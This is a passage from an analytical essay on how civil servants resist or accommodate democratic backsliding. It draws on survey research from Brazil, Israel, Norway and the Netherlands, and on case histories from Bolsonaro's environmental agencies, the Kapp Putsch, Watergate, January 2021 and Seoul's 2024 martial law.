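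In both experiments, support encouraged resistance, but colleagues' support encouraged informal resistance in the earlier one and open resistance in the later one. The change of government might explain this difference. Some officials reported threats, harassment and lawsuits under Bolsonaro, so even those with loyal colleagues had good reason to act discreetly. The samples also differ, and the earlier results are preliminary. In *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, Kucinskas and Silveira interviewed 82 Brazilian and 79 American civil servants and also found that supportive professional cultures helped them act on principle.

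If associations give officials the confidence to object, a leader has a reason to weaken those associations. Sharon Gilad, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, told the Review that the conjoint experiment should draw attention to how authoritarian populists undermine or co-opt unions, professional associations and oversight bodies. A leader who does this need not punish individual officials, because each will feel more alone.

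Managers' signals can also affect how officials respond. *Does Bureaucracy Strike Back?*, by Geys, van Luttervelt and colleagues, tested this with randomised survey experiments on Norwegian central government officials. The paper was on the programme of *Bureaucratic Responses to Democratic Erosion*, a European Consortium for Political Research conference panel in September 2026. When the hypothetical government was weakening democratic institutions, officials were less loyal to its wishes, more willing to sabotage them, more willing to object inside and outside the organisation, and more likely to consider leaving. They were even more inclined to object or consider leaving if their manager signalled willingness to go along with the government.

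A related preprint, *A Bulwark of Democracy?*, adds a version of the study with American civil servants. Like the Norwegians, they were more likely to consider leaving under a compliant manager, but they were less inclined to take their concerns to that manager. The Norwegians may have expected a compliant manager to hear them out, while the Americans may have expected retaliation or thought objecting was pointless. The preprint concludes that managers who stress democratic values can act as a bulwark of democracy. The results on leaving support this, because such managers would probably keep more of their worried staff. The Norwegian results on objecting are less clear, since staff objected more when the manager seemed ready to give in, perhaps because staff with a principled manager have less to object to.

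A Dutch survey suggests that managers can also encourage officials to object openly rather than covertly. In *Political Polarization and Bureaucratic Dissent*, a paper for the same panel, Herms found that officials spoke up more internally where they felt safe to do so, and that covert dissent was less common where the organisational climate was more ethical. Even a government that distrusts its officials could benefit, because it can reply to objections it hears. But these are only correlations, and officials who are inclined to speak up may also see their workplace as safer.

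### Israel in 2023

The Israeli research differs from all of these because the officials were reacting to a real government. Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition took office on December 29, 2022. Five days later the justice minister, Yariv Levin, presented what opponents called the legal overhaul, and mass protests followed. The overhaul would have changed the balance of power on the committee that selects judges, let parliament re-enact laws that the Supreme Court had struck down, and limited the court's power to overturn executive decisions. It would also have replaced career legal advisers in ministries with political appointees, directly threatening some of the officials themselves.

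*Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 394 mid-level and senior officials from 27 ministries, conducted between February 16 and March 7, 2023, while parliament was debating the bills. Among officials who saw a greater threat to democracy than the median respondent, 36 percent said they would be highly likely to leave if offered a job outside government at similar pay, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Officials were also asked whether they expected to voice their views more, and to work harder, in the next five years than before. On each question, 17 percent of the more worried group said yes, compared with 28 percent of the others. About 60 percent of all respondents expected no change in either.

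Officials who thought democracy was in danger expected ministers to promote loyalists over competent staff. This expectation statistically accounted for part of their wish to leave and much of their reluctance to speak up or work harder. Many feared becoming accomplices, according to written comments from 183 respondents, interviews with 20 officials and a focus group with five. One interviewee said, "I do not want to be part of a government that hurts the citizens." A legal adviser expected to be reduced to drafting whatever politicians wanted.

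The wish to leave is an unusual reaction among career officials to a government they dislike. Alon-Barkat and colleagues cite research from stable democracies that found civil servants who disagree with their political superiors seldom quit, though they may work less hard. Leaving is especially damaging to a civil service career in Israel, because the government fills most senior posts from within and officials who quit have difficulty returning.

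Some of them acted on their intentions. In May 2024 the researchers contacted the 50 mid-level and senior respondents who had left an email address, and 43 replied. Of the ten who had expressed a high or very high intention to leave, seven had left or actively looked for work outside government, compared with five of the 21 who had expressed a low or very low intention. These numbers are small, and looking for a job is not the same as leaving one, but few other studies of officials' reactions to backsliding compare answers with later behaviour.

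The sample is also a weakness. The topic was too sensitive for official channels, so the researchers recruited respondents through universities, personal contacts and social media. The respondents were younger, more educated and more senior than the population they came from, and only four were Palestinian citizens of Israel. The main results held up when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for some of these imbalances. Because nearly all the answers were collected at one point in time, the survey cannot prove that fear for democracy caused the wish to leave. Unhappy officials may instead be gloomier about both their jobs and their country.

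### Why officials disagree about the threat

Most officials in the Israeli survey thought democracy was in danger, but some thought the overhaul would make Israel more democratic. One supporter wrote that civil servants obstructed ministers with everything from legitimate persuasion to tricks and leaks, leaving ministers with little power against them. Another regarded ministries' legal advisers as a roadblock to every policy. These officials were making the "deep state" complaint about their own colleagues, and their experience deserves some weight.

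The researchers asked civil servants about their religiosity rather than how they had voted, which they expected officials to find an inappropriate question. Among Jewish Israelis, religiosity closely tracks support for the two political blocs. Women and less religious officials saw a greater threat to democracy. Together, religiosity and gender explained 46.5 percent of the variation in how threatened officials felt, in a pattern similar to the one among ordinary citizens. However, the way the researchers measured threat made this result more likely. To avoid a sensitive question, they mostly asked whether officials' family and close friends thought democracy was in danger, so the answers partly reflected officials' social circles.

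The researchers favour motivated reasoning as the explanation: people tend to accept arguments that suit their side and look hard for faults in those that don't. Officials are citizens with relatives, friends and party loyalties, and their training does not remove these ties. One official may see a judge's removal as an attack on the courts, while another sees it as an overdue correction.

Civil servants' willingness to serve also depends on which government is in office. Curaçao Chronicle's *Rising number of Dutch civil servants refuse to serve every government unconditionally* (2025) reports a poll in which 30 percent of Dutch civil servants said in May 2025 that they could and wanted to serve any government, down from 36 percent the previous September. St. Maarten News's *Dutch civil servants increasingly draw the line on moral grounds, survey finds* gives the sample as more than 1,350.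 Respondents cited democratic values, human rights and the political direction of the cabinet then in office. A professional might cite the first two under any government, but the third sounds more like ordinary disagreement.

Principle seems to play some part. In Herms's Dutch data, officials strongly committed to democratic norms were more likely to dissent, especially when they perceived a threat to democracy. But partisanship distorts that perception, so officials who sincerely value democracy and support the government may see no threat and never consider whether to resist.

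Partisanship also complicates the Brazilian results. Schuster and colleagues asked what officials would do about a policy they were convinced was harmful. Officials of any political persuasion can believe that about a policy, as the American immigration agents who sued over Obama's directives did. The researchers accept that sabotage driven only by a clash of values can undermine democracy, and argue that Temer's case was clear enough to set the problem aside. That reasoning works for one discredited president, but it does not make a high score on their sabotage scale a sign of good judgement.

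Division also makes collective resistance harder. Officials who suspect one another of partisanship are less likely to discuss a doubtful order openly, so each knows less about who else would refuse. An objection also carries less weight if the minister can dismiss it as partisan. In Granovetter's terms, officials in a divided office would need more colleagues to join them before they refused, and would find fewer willing to do so.

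### Imagined orders and real ones

Threatened officials resist in the Brazilian findings and withdraw in the Israeli ones, partly because the officials answered different questions. The Israelis said how often they would express views about their unit's general work over five years, while the Brazilians said whether they would object to one harmful policy. An official could easily plan to say less at meetings and look for another job, yet still refuse a plainly illegal order in the meantime.

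The national civil services also differ. Brazil recruits career officials by written exam, and most federal officials belong to unions. Israel's civil service had been through a two-year budget freeze, growing conflict with politicians and increasing politicisation before the overhaul began. Alon-Barkat and colleagues suggest that this history may explain why their respondents withdrew instead of resisting.

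Officials are probably more willing to defy an order in a survey than at work. The questionnaire usually states that the policy is harmful or undemocratic, which is the point real officials disagree about. Real instructions seldom come with such a label, and many look lawful. Respondents also risk nothing by their answers, whereas officials who refuse a real order may lose their posts. Guedes-Neto warns that, because of these risks, the share of officials who would actually sabotage authoritarian policies may be smaller than the experiments suggest, and cites research showing that survey experiments tend to produce larger effects than natural settings do.

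The experiments also simplify what officials know about one another. Respondents in the conjoint experiment knew whether their colleagues supported them, while an official given a real order often finds out only after refusing. But some people may behave better than they would have predicted. Few of the South Korean soldiers sent to the National Assembly in 2024, for example, could have thought through their decision beforehand.

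Timing may matter most. Backsliding takes years, and the officials most likely to resist may have left by the time the worst orders arrive. Surveys of what officials would do if the order came tomorrow can miss this, a concern shared by both the Brazilian and the Israeli researchers. Schuster and colleagues found that officials who would often quit over a harmful policy were also more likely to fight it. Of these officials, 79 percent would often object and 11 percent would engage in sabotage, compared with 56 and 3 percent of the others.

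As a rough estimate from those figures, the share of officials willing to object would fall from 64 to 56 percent if everyone in the first group left and their replacements behaved like those who had stayed. The share willing to sabotage would fall from about 6 to 3 percent. The real change could be smaller, since many who talk of quitting never do, or much larger, since a leader would be unlikely to choose replacements at random. In Israel, Alon-Barkat and colleagues expect such departures to leave a civil service that increasingly sympathises with the government and so sees less to resist.

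In the three-country comparison, Brazilian officials expressed the greatest willingness to resist, and they had strong legal protection. Yet Bersch and Lotta concluded in *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, from more than 100 interviews with public officials, that Bolsonaro overcame the bureaucracy's initial resistance and came to dominate many key parts of it.

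## Slowing orders through procedure, and how leaders overcome it

Before an order affects anyone, officials usually have to check its legality, gather evidence, consult the people it concerns and write down their reasons. Each stage takes time, and career staff tend to know the stages far better than a new minister does. Officials in Brazil's environmental agencies used that knowledge to hold up much of President Bolsonaro's programme at first. They lost the advantage to a minister who also knew administrative law, and Bolsonaro's government won much of its contest with the civil service by using procedure itself.

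### One order, stage by stage

Suppose a US president wants to punish a television station for its news coverage. The chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that licenses broadcasters, tells staff to begin revoking the station's licence.

A staff lawyer first has to find a legal ground for revoking a broadcaster's licence. The Communications Act lists the grounds, which include lying in a licence application and repeatedly breaking the commission's rules. Hostile coverage is not on the list, and the act forbids the commission to censor broadcasts. A lawyer who writes this in a memo delays the order by doing the job. The chair can then ask a more willing lawyer, or tell staff to look for a ground that the act recognises.

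If the chair chooses repeated rule-breaking as the grounds, the commission has the burden of proof, so engineers and investigators must go through the station's logs and the complaints against it. If they accurately report that they found nothing serious, the chair has a weak case. The chair depends on these specialists because someone without technical training can't easily tell a minor transmitter fault from a serious one.

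Next, the commission must order the station to explain why it should keep its licence, give it at least 30 days to respond and offer a hearing. Staff cannot lawfully skip these steps, even if they support the chair. Meanwhile the station's lawyers, members of Congress and reporters learn what the commission is planning.

Finally, the commission has to put its findings and reasons in writing, and the station can challenge them in court. Written records can defeat a government, as they did in 2019 after the first Trump administration tried to add a citizenship question to the census. The administration claimed that the question would help enforce voting rights, but documents showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and looked for a justification afterwards. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived, and the administration dropped the plan. This outcome required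 someone to keep the correspondence, but did not require any official to disobey an order.

Officials may lawfully insist on all these stages and carry them out thoroughly, but they may not lose the file, invent a consultation or hold back a finished draft. Many actions fall in between, such as asking for one more month of logs, which could be diligence or obstruction depending on the official's reasons.

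Procedure rarely stops an order by itself. It gives other people time to act and evidence to use, so it works best where courts, legislators and reporters are independent. It also works best against new leaders, because an agency chair who doesn't know which steps the law requires and which are only habit has to take the staff's word for it.

### Early success in Brazil's environmental agencies

Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019 after promising to end the "industry" of environmental fines and shrink protected areas. The environmental agencies seemed well placed to resist him. Strong laws protected the forest, and the agencies had tenured staff who were recruited on merit and had long experience of reducing deforestation.

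Bersch and Lotta reconstructed the events that followed using documents, press reports and interviews, which they held with officials in 15 federal organisations between February and September 2021. They sought out officials who had resisted in defence of the law, and found them mainly through other interviewees. The study therefore describes the struggle in detail from one side, and it cannot show how many officials resisted.

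At first, the officials' main advantage was their knowledge of procedure. One recalled that the new appointees "did not know the procedures", so it was easy to tell them that the rules forbade something. Another, whose department changed chiefs every month, deliberately did nothing to help the newcomers learn the process. The government also weakened itself by leaving many of its roughly 25,000 political posts vacant, and for two years it had no coalition in Congress that could pass its laws.

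Some officials went beyond procedure. They sent reports to organisations that could sue the government, wrote anonymous articles and secretly attended international meetings that the government had banned. Others looked busy while choosing work that did nothing for the president's agenda. Officials also protected one another. One chief forbade a woman to enter information in the agency's system because managers wanted no formal record of a decision. Her colleagues all entered it together, which meant the chief would have had to punish the whole team.

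### How the government adjusted

Brazil's environment minister, Ricardo Salles, was a lawyer who had dealt with similar resistance while running São Paulo state's environment department. Much of the country's environmental protection rests on decrees, agency rules and legal opinions, which the executive can change without Congress. At a cabinet meeting on April 22, 2020, Salles urged ministers to push through deregulation while the press was busy with the pandemic. He summed up the method as "legal opinion, signature". A Supreme Court justice released a video of the meeting a month later.

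Bersch and Lotta cite a report by the Brazilian Climate Observatory, a network of environmental groups, that counted more than 600 important regulatory changes in the environmental agencies. Many needed only the minister's signature. Officials who had been able to fine offenders now needed permission from a committee of political appointees, most of them from the military. The government also split highway projects into smaller parts to avoid the usual environmental review.

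Such changes removed the stages at which officials could delay orders. In the first section's calculation, cutting the ten steps to three would raise the order's chance of success from 35 to 73 percent without replacing anyone.

Salles also made it harder for officials to get help from outside. In March 2019 the ministry banned staff from giving interviews or publishing documents, and extended the ban to the agency that fines environmental offenders and the institute that conserves biodiversity. In May 2020 the government barred environmental staff from posting on their own social media.

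Personnel changes followed the same pattern. In April 2019 Salles threatened the institute's staff with disciplinary proceedings for missing a meeting with his rural supporters, though the staff had not been invited. The institute's president and then all its directors resigned, which let the government fill their posts with military police officers from São Paulo. Elsewhere, the ministry kept some technical staff at first. One interviewee came to believe that it kept them only to train the newcomers, after which outsiders replaced them.

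The officials' collective defiance had worked, so the ministry began targeting officials individually. Brazilian agencies can open a disciplinary case on little evidence against an official, who then has to find a lawyer and may be dismissed. The number of cases in the ministry more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, when it opened 103. Officials described an atmosphere of surveillance. In one office, managers took down the walls and put the political appointees in a separate room from which they could watch everyone else. One interviewee recalled a military officer placing a gun on the table at a meeting. In 2020 alone, a tenth of the ministry's civil servants left.

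Similar methods then appeared across the government. From March 2021, for example, political appointees had to review research by the government's economic institute before the institute could publish it. Bersch and Lotta could not establish whether other ministries copied Salles or developed the methods independently.

Lotta, Fernandez and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship between Politicians and Bureaucrats during the Bolsonaro Government*, drew on nearly 200 interviews and found that officials and politicians learned from each other's moves. They classify both sides' tactics as formal (such as going to court) or informal (such as sabotage), and as individual or collective. The government moved from informal attacks on all environmental staff, such as Bolsonaro's hostile speeches, to formal action against individual staff. The two studies share an author and may share some interviews,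 so they are not fully independent.

### Why tenure did not protect the agencies

Bolsonaro's government never abolished tenure. In 2020 it proposed a constitutional amendment to do so, but could not get enough support in Congress, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Legal Profession in the Executive Branch* (2025). Tenure protected officials' jobs, but not their management posts, powers, budgets or freedom to speak. In its first year, the government cut the budget of the national climate policy by 95 percent. A tenured inspector can do little to stop illegal logging if a committee of appointees has to approve every fine. Morais de Sa e Silva's *Policy dismantling by capacity manipulation in a context of democratic backsliding* describes how the government dismantled policies by manipulating what agencies were able to do.

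Officials who remained often stopped speaking up. Career officials often see loyalists appointed from outside as illegitimate, and *(Mis)Led by an Outsider* (Story, Lotta and Tavares, 2023) links such appointments to abusive supervision, disengagement and silence.

Legal review was also a weaker barrier than it looked. Every rule issued by a Brazilian president or agency needs an opinion from a lawyer in the Federal Attorney General's Office, whose nearly 8,000 lawyers enter by competitive exam and have tenure. Salles still got his changes, and wanted the office to supply legal "artillery" to defend them. The lawyers' exact role is unclear, but Verfassungsblog notes that the government could not have issued the rules without their opinions.

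But after Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, the attorney general refused to help him stay in power. An aide asked about a fringe reading of the constitution that would let the president call in the armed forces to settle disputes between branches of government. The attorney general replied that this reading was wrong, and later testified that he had told Bolsonaro there was no legal argument for overturning the result.

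Legal review probably works better on one large question with a clear answer than on hundreds of small ones. A lawyer could make a case for many of Salles's changes individually, but not for a coup. The attorney general also had less to lose by then, because Bolsonaro was due to leave office and tenure would let the attorney general stay on as a government lawyer even if dismissed from the top post.

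Cingolani and Spanghero-Lotta (2026), in *A model of bureaucratic capacities against democratic backsliding*, theorise that an agency's ability to resist depends on its incentives to assert its autonomy and its access to strategic government resources that others lack. A tax authority, for example, might have both a reputation for impartiality to defend and records that a minister cannot get anywhere else. Most research looks at the attitudes of individual officials or at each side's legal strategies rather than at the organisation.

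The model fits the Brazilian case fairly well. The government weakened the environmental agencies' resources by curbing their power to fine, controlling publication of their data and gaining its own command of the rules. It also weakened officials' incentive to defend the agencies' autonomy by making that personally dangerous. Those still willing to resist had few means left. But the model was fitted to this case after the event, and it still needs testing against agencies that fared differently.

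Donadelli and Peci, in *Regulatory independence and technical expertise under populism*, chose to compare four agencies that Bolsonaro attacked. The health and film regulators had formal independence, while the environmental enforcement agency and the indigenous-affairs foundation did not. They expected independence and expertise to help agencies resist. The health regulator's record offers some support for this, since it authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for young children in December 2021 despite Bolsonaro's open hostility. Its directors had fixed terms, so he could not replace them as Salles had replaced managers.

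### Caution in the first Trump administration

American officials had a similar opportunity to resist in 2017, but career staff seldom took it. Donald Trump's transition had gone badly, his appointees fought among themselves, and some did not understand the basics of their agencies' work. For *Walking the Moral Tightrope*, Kucinskas and Zylan (2023) conducted 127 interviews with mid-level and senior officials over the course of the presidency. Hamilton College (2024), where Kucinskas teaches, reported that most "largely sought to comply at work" despite widespread dissatisfaction.

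In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, Kucinskas said the researchers spoke to 66 officials and contractors serving under Trump and, for comparison, 11 people who had worked in contested agencies under earlier presidents. Only about five people resisted overtly. Slow-walking, the deliberate delay that critics often allege, was rare because it went against officials' idea of serving the government. More often, officials replaced the words "climate change" with something like "community remediation", or kept notes on appointees' conduct. Some said they reworded projects whenever the administration changed.

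The few who went further felt safe when they did. One lawyer told an appointee that what he wanted was illegal, and refused to sign a document after someone edited it to say the opposite of what she meant. Another Republican appointee, several levels above her, protected her. Another official ran his work as he thought best while the post above him was vacant, but did so less once an appointee arrived.

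Some of this caution came from fear, since interviewees reported that appointees demoted, isolated or dismissed people even for asking questions. But many also believed that obedience was part of their job. *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency Under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025) lists the loyalties American officials try to reconcile, including those to the law, their profession, the public and, increasingly in recent decades, the president. Kucinskas, writing in The Conversation, found that officials generally did their best to support a decision once appointees had made it. A few slowed work they thought would harm the public.

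The researchers struggled to find people willing to be interviewed. The 391 questionnaires they collected at two protest marches in Washington led to only seven interviews, and they found most of the other participants through professional networks. No Republicans took part. Kucinskas argues that a sample tilted toward Trump's opponents should have contained more resistance than the workforce as a whole. This argument works well against claims of a widespread revolt but less well against claims of hidden sabotage, because saboteurs had the most to lose by confiding in a stranger.

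Kucinskas and Silveira interviewed officials who served under Trump and Bolsonaro, looking for "moral courage", meaning principled action despite political pressure and personal risk. The Brazilians tended to act together and visibly, while the Americans tended to act alone and cautiously. In both countries, moral courage was associated with commitment to the agency's mission, confidence that one could make a difference, long reflection on moral questions and civic engagement.

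The study does not measure how common these acts were, or whether acting together worked better. History may explain some of the difference between the Brazilian and American officials. Bersch and Lotta note that many Brazilian officials remember the military dictatorship and saw Bolsonaro's appointment of military officers to civilian posts as a return to it. The first Trump administration was also less systematic in the pressure it applied. American officials avoided attention and mostly kept their jobs, while the Brazilians blocked more orders in the first months and then drew a harsher response.

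### Ordinary slowness and the risk of a crackdown

Observers often cannot tell procedural resistance from ordinary slowness. Kucinskas said of her own study that some friction between appointees and career staff is normal, so it is hard to tell when resistance begins. The Brazilian official who declined to help each new chief would have looked to outsiders like someone with nothing to do. Researchers therefore depend on what officials say about their own motives.

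General slowness is also a poor safeguard because it affects good and bad orders alike. Italy's populist governments of 2018 to 2020 tried to politicise the civil service, but a study described by Bocconi University found the service's structure mostly unchanged afterwards. The researchers call this "resilience without resistance" because officials kept their status and power without actively defending democratic principles.

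Officials can partly meet the objection by asking whether they would demand the same step from a minister they supported, and by writing down their reason. The objection applies strongly to silent stalling and much less to a lawyer's written opinion. But openness can put officials' jobs at risk. Managers eventually removed one Brazilian official who had begun documenting everything in technical reports.

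Visible delay may also provoke the leader into removing the obstacles, and some of the Brazilian evidence supports this. The government targeted individuals after staff had successfully defended one another, and officials who cited a rule to block an order showed appointees which rule to change. But the ban on interviews and the first disciplinary threats came within four months of the government taking office. Salles had also opened investigations to frighten civil servants in São Paulo, so he would probably have done much the same in Brasília even if officials there had been more compliant.

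The American case suggests that caution gives officials limited protection, because a leader who wants control of the agencies can accuse them of obstruction whatever they do. Trump's allies alleged widespread obstruction to justify plans to make career staff easier to dismiss, though Kucinskas found little of it even among officials who disliked Trump.

Delay is most useful if someone outside the agency acts before the leader learns to get around it. In Brazil, courts and Congress blocked parts of Bolsonaro's agenda, and Salles eventually lost his post, largely because sanctions over deforestation kept farmers from selling some crops. By then the damage was extensive. Bersch and Lotta cite satellite data suggesting that Brazil lost twice as much forest in 2022 as it had on average between 2010 and early 2021. Officials have even less time if a leader has already learned from a first term.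 Hamilton College reports that Kucinskas warned of the danger from a more competent autocratic leader, and that Trump has returned with more experience.

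## Open refusal, mass resignation and replacement

Officials who have no procedural ways left to resist an order can still refuse openly. The leader can then look for someone else to carry it out, so a refusal stops the order only if that search fails or takes too long. The search fails if only a few people have the authority the task requires, or if all the likely replacements also refuse. It takes too long if the leader faces a deadline, or if a court, the legislature or protesters intervene first.

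The best-known refusals had very different outcomes. An attempted coup in Berlin collapsed within five days in 1920, and martial law in Seoul lasted six hours in 2024. But in 1973 President Richard Nixon removed a prosecutor in one evening, even though two officials had refused to dismiss him. The main refusers in Washington in 1973 and 2021 were political appointees, and those in Seoul were mostly soldiers, although these cases are often cited as proof of what civil servants can do.

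### Missing signatures in Berlin, 1920

In February 1920 the German government ordered a nationalist naval brigade of about 5,000 men to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz defied the order, and on the night of March 12 the brigade marched on Berlin to put Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, in power. The defence minister, Gustav Noske, wanted to fight, but all except one of the generals he consulted advised against it, and this refusal by the government's own officers helped the coup.

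Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, describes the next morning in the Chancellery, where he was a senior civil servant. Most of the ministers had fled. He remembered that decrees looked unconvincing without an official stamp, so he hid the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man accompanied by two soldiers with hand grenades then asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and walked out with the stamps. His superior, the Chancellery's state secretary, had already turned his back on Kapp in the entrance hall.

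According to *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, Kapp asked the Reichsbank, the central bank, for ten million marks. The bank requested an authorised official's signature, but none of the ministries' undersecretaries would sign. The cashier also refused Kapp's own signature, even though his troops held the capital. Kapp never filled some cabinet posts, and officials in the government grain bureau threatened to strike. His daughter, who was to draft the new regime's manifesto, found no typist or typewriter at the Chancellery, so the manifesto missed the Sunday papers.

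Sharp was a leading advocate of nonviolent resistance, and so is Martin, who tells the same story about the bank in *Social defence* (1991). Both rely on the military historian D. J. Goodspeed, so their accounts are not independent. But GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, also reports that the Reichsbank refused to pay.

The officials' loyalty to the republic is less certain. Brecht credits "the loyalty of most state secretaries", but he was one of the few members of the social elite who defended the republic, and may have been generous to his colleagues. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, a timeline that cites the historian Eberhard Kolb, calls the ministries' approach "wait-and-see". Many senior officials had made their careers under the Kaiser and sympathised with the coup, and in the eastern provinces the bureaucracy followed Kapp. But Kapp needed signatures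 within days, so officials in Berlin who waited to see who would win were of no more use to him than those loyal to the republic.

The officials had good reason to expect Kapp to lose, because the Social Democrats in the government had called a general strike. Up to 12 million workers took part, and by March 15 Berlin had no traffic, electricity, gas or water. Kapp gave up on March 17. Brecht attributes the collapse equally to the shallowness of the plot, the workers' resistance and the state secretaries' conduct. Nobody can say whether the officials would have held out for a month without the strike.

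Brecht also explains why the same civil service offered so little resistance to Hitler. In 1920 the constitutional president opposed Kapp, so officials could refuse Kapp and still obey the head of state. In 1932 and 1933 the president himself appointed the new chancellors, so officials could resist only by defying their lawful superior. Elected leaders who expand their power are nearly always their officials' lawful superiors, so the Kapp Putsch is a poor guide to how officials will treat them.

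*The Anti-Coup* (2003), by Sharp and Bruce Jenkins, based a general theory partly on this case. They argued that plotters who occupy government buildings do not yet control the state, and that officials can deny them control by refusing to cooperate. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) accepts the basic argument but notes that it rests on three failed coups, which Sharp and Jenkins did not compare with coups that succeeded despite resistance.

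### Nixon finds a third official, 1973

Archibald Cox was the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, including whether President Nixon had helped cover up a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters. Cox insisted that the White House obey a court order to hand over recordings of Nixon's conversations. On Saturday, October 20, 1973, Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post the same evening. The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, signed the letter of dismissal. All three were political appointees. Newspapers soon called the episode the Saturday Night Massacre.

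During their Senate confirmations, Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both promised not to remove the special prosecutor except for "extraordinary improprieties". Ruckelshaus said in 2009 that an official owes the president great loyalty but that in this case "the line was bright and the decision was simple", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watergate’s Saturday Night Massacre gets more interesting with age* (2013). Bork had made no such promise and believed that the president had the power to dismiss Cox.

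Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had both refused Nixon's order to dismiss Cox, urged Bork to comply if his conscience allowed it. Ruckelshaus recalled that the department's chain of command stopped at the solicitor general, so nobody knew what would happen if Bork refused too, and that he and Richardson feared for the stability of the government. The Daily Beast reports that Bork had intended to resign, and that Richardson was afraid the White House would send one of its own lawyers to run the department and dismiss Cox anyway. A collective refusal might have stopped Nixon, at least for a few days, but it did not happen, partly because the people best placed to organise it thought it too dangerous.

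Western Union reported 71,000 telegrams about Cox's dismissal at its Washington office in the first 36 hours, and within days a poll found slightly more Americans for impeachment than against it. On November 1, less than two weeks after the dismissal, the administration chose a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Nixon could remove Jaworski only with the agreement of specified leaders in Congress, a protection Cox had not had. Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, called the public reaction a "firestorm", and the Los Angeles Times' *Take the Watergate Label Off Bork* credits that reaction with forcing Nixon to accept Jaworski. Nixon resigned the following August.

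On November 14 the federal judge Gesell (1973) ruled in *Nader v. Bork* that the dismissal was illegal, because the department's own regulation allowed removal only for extraordinary improprieties and the government admitted there had been none. Bork had cancelled the regulation three days after the dismissal and brought back a nearly identical one less than three weeks later, a reversal the judge called "a ruse". The ruling did not return Cox to his job, because he had already gone back to Harvard and had not asked to be reinstated.

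The resignations contributed to this outcome, but it is hard to say how much. Firing the man who was demanding the president's tapes would probably have caused an uproar even if Richardson had signed the letter. The resignations made it harder for Nixon to present the firing as routine, since two of his own appointees had given up their posts over it. The opposition party also controlled Congress. In 2017, when President Donald Trump was hinting that he might remove the special counsel Robert Mueller, Ruckelshaus told PBS News Hour that Trump could "keep going down the list" of department employees until someone agreed. He expected the public to punish Trump for it, as it had punished Nixon, but noted that Trump's own party controlled Congress.

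### A threat made before the decision, January 2021

After Trump lost the 2020 election, his acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, would not endorse his false claims of fraud. Trump came close to replacing him with Jeffrey Clark, who was running the Justice Department's Civil Division and was willing to endorse them. Clark had drafted a letter urging Georgia officials to call a special session of the state legislature about the result, and Trump considered giving him Rosen's job so that the department would send it.

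On January 3, 2021, three days before Congress was due to count the electoral votes, Trump met Rosen, Clark and other lawyers at the White House. Rosen testified to the Senate that Trump opened by remarking that Rosen would do nothing to overturn the result (Washington Post, quoted in Common Dreams 2021). Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, told Trump that all the assistant attorneys general would resign if Clark took over, and that US attorneys and others might follow. PBS reports that the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, called Clark's letter a "murder-suicide pact" and also threatened to quit. The meeting lasted about three hours, and Michigan Public (2021) reports that Trump gave up the plan only at the end.

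Most of these details come from *Subverting Justice*, a report by the Senate Judiciary Committee's Democratic majority staff, who interviewed Rosen and Donoghue. Clark declined a voluntary interview. The committee's Republicans argued from the same evidence that Trump had followed his advisers' advice, as a president should. In both accounts the advisers changed the outcome, but the Republican one omits that their advice included a threat to resign.

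The threat worked even though Clark, the intended replacement, was in the room. He could have signed the letter that same night, but its value depended on people believing that the Justice Department stood behind it, and they would have stopped believing that once the department's leaders resigned. Trump also had no time to rebuild the department's leadership, because Congress was about to count the votes and his term had 17 days left. A president in the first year of a term could have accepted the resignations and spent the next three years filling the posts.

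The timing of the threat also mattered. In 1973 the refusers resigned after Nixon had given the order, when he could avoid the damage only by backing down in public. Donoghue and the others warned Trump of the consequences of appointing Clark while he could still drop the idea and deny that he had ever been serious. Here too, the people who made the threat were appointees, most of whom Trump had chosen himself. The career staff never had to decide what they would do under Clark.

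### Orders that officers did not pass on, Seoul 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so Yoon needed fewer than 151 of the 300 members to vote for lifting it. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and Yoon ordered two generals to seize the building.

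Both generals might have seemed reliable. Lee Jin-woo, who led the command that defends the capital, had gone to the same high school as Yoon. Kwak Jong-geun, head of the special forces, owed his rank to Yoon's government, after earlier governments had passed him over three times. Both sent troops. Kwak later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the door and bring out the people inside, whom Kwak took to be the lawmakers. Yoon disputed this.

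The refusals that mattered came from lower-ranking officers, who mostly did not pass orders on. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded one of Lee's units, told the Constitutional Court in February 2025 that Lee had ordered him to enter the assembly and drag out lawmakers. Cho asked Lee to reconsider, and told the troops still on their way not to cross the bridge to the island where the assembly stands. In April, Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, testified at Yoon's criminal trial that he had received a similar order and had not given it to his men.

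Procedure also delayed the troops. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the capital's defence command says he repeatedly withheld clearance for the special forces' helicopters to enter restricted airspace because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. His superiors overrode him, but the helicopters arrived roughly 40 minutes late. The assembly voted about two and a half hours after Yoon's declaration, so the delay took up about a quarter of the time he had.

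The civilians who refused had less effect. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service and a political appointee, testified that Yoon told him to help round up politicians and that he did not act on the order. Ryu Hyuk, a senior official at the justice ministry, resigned that night rather than attend a meeting on martial law. His resignation was one of the clearest refusals by a civilian official, but it did not affect what happened at the assembly.

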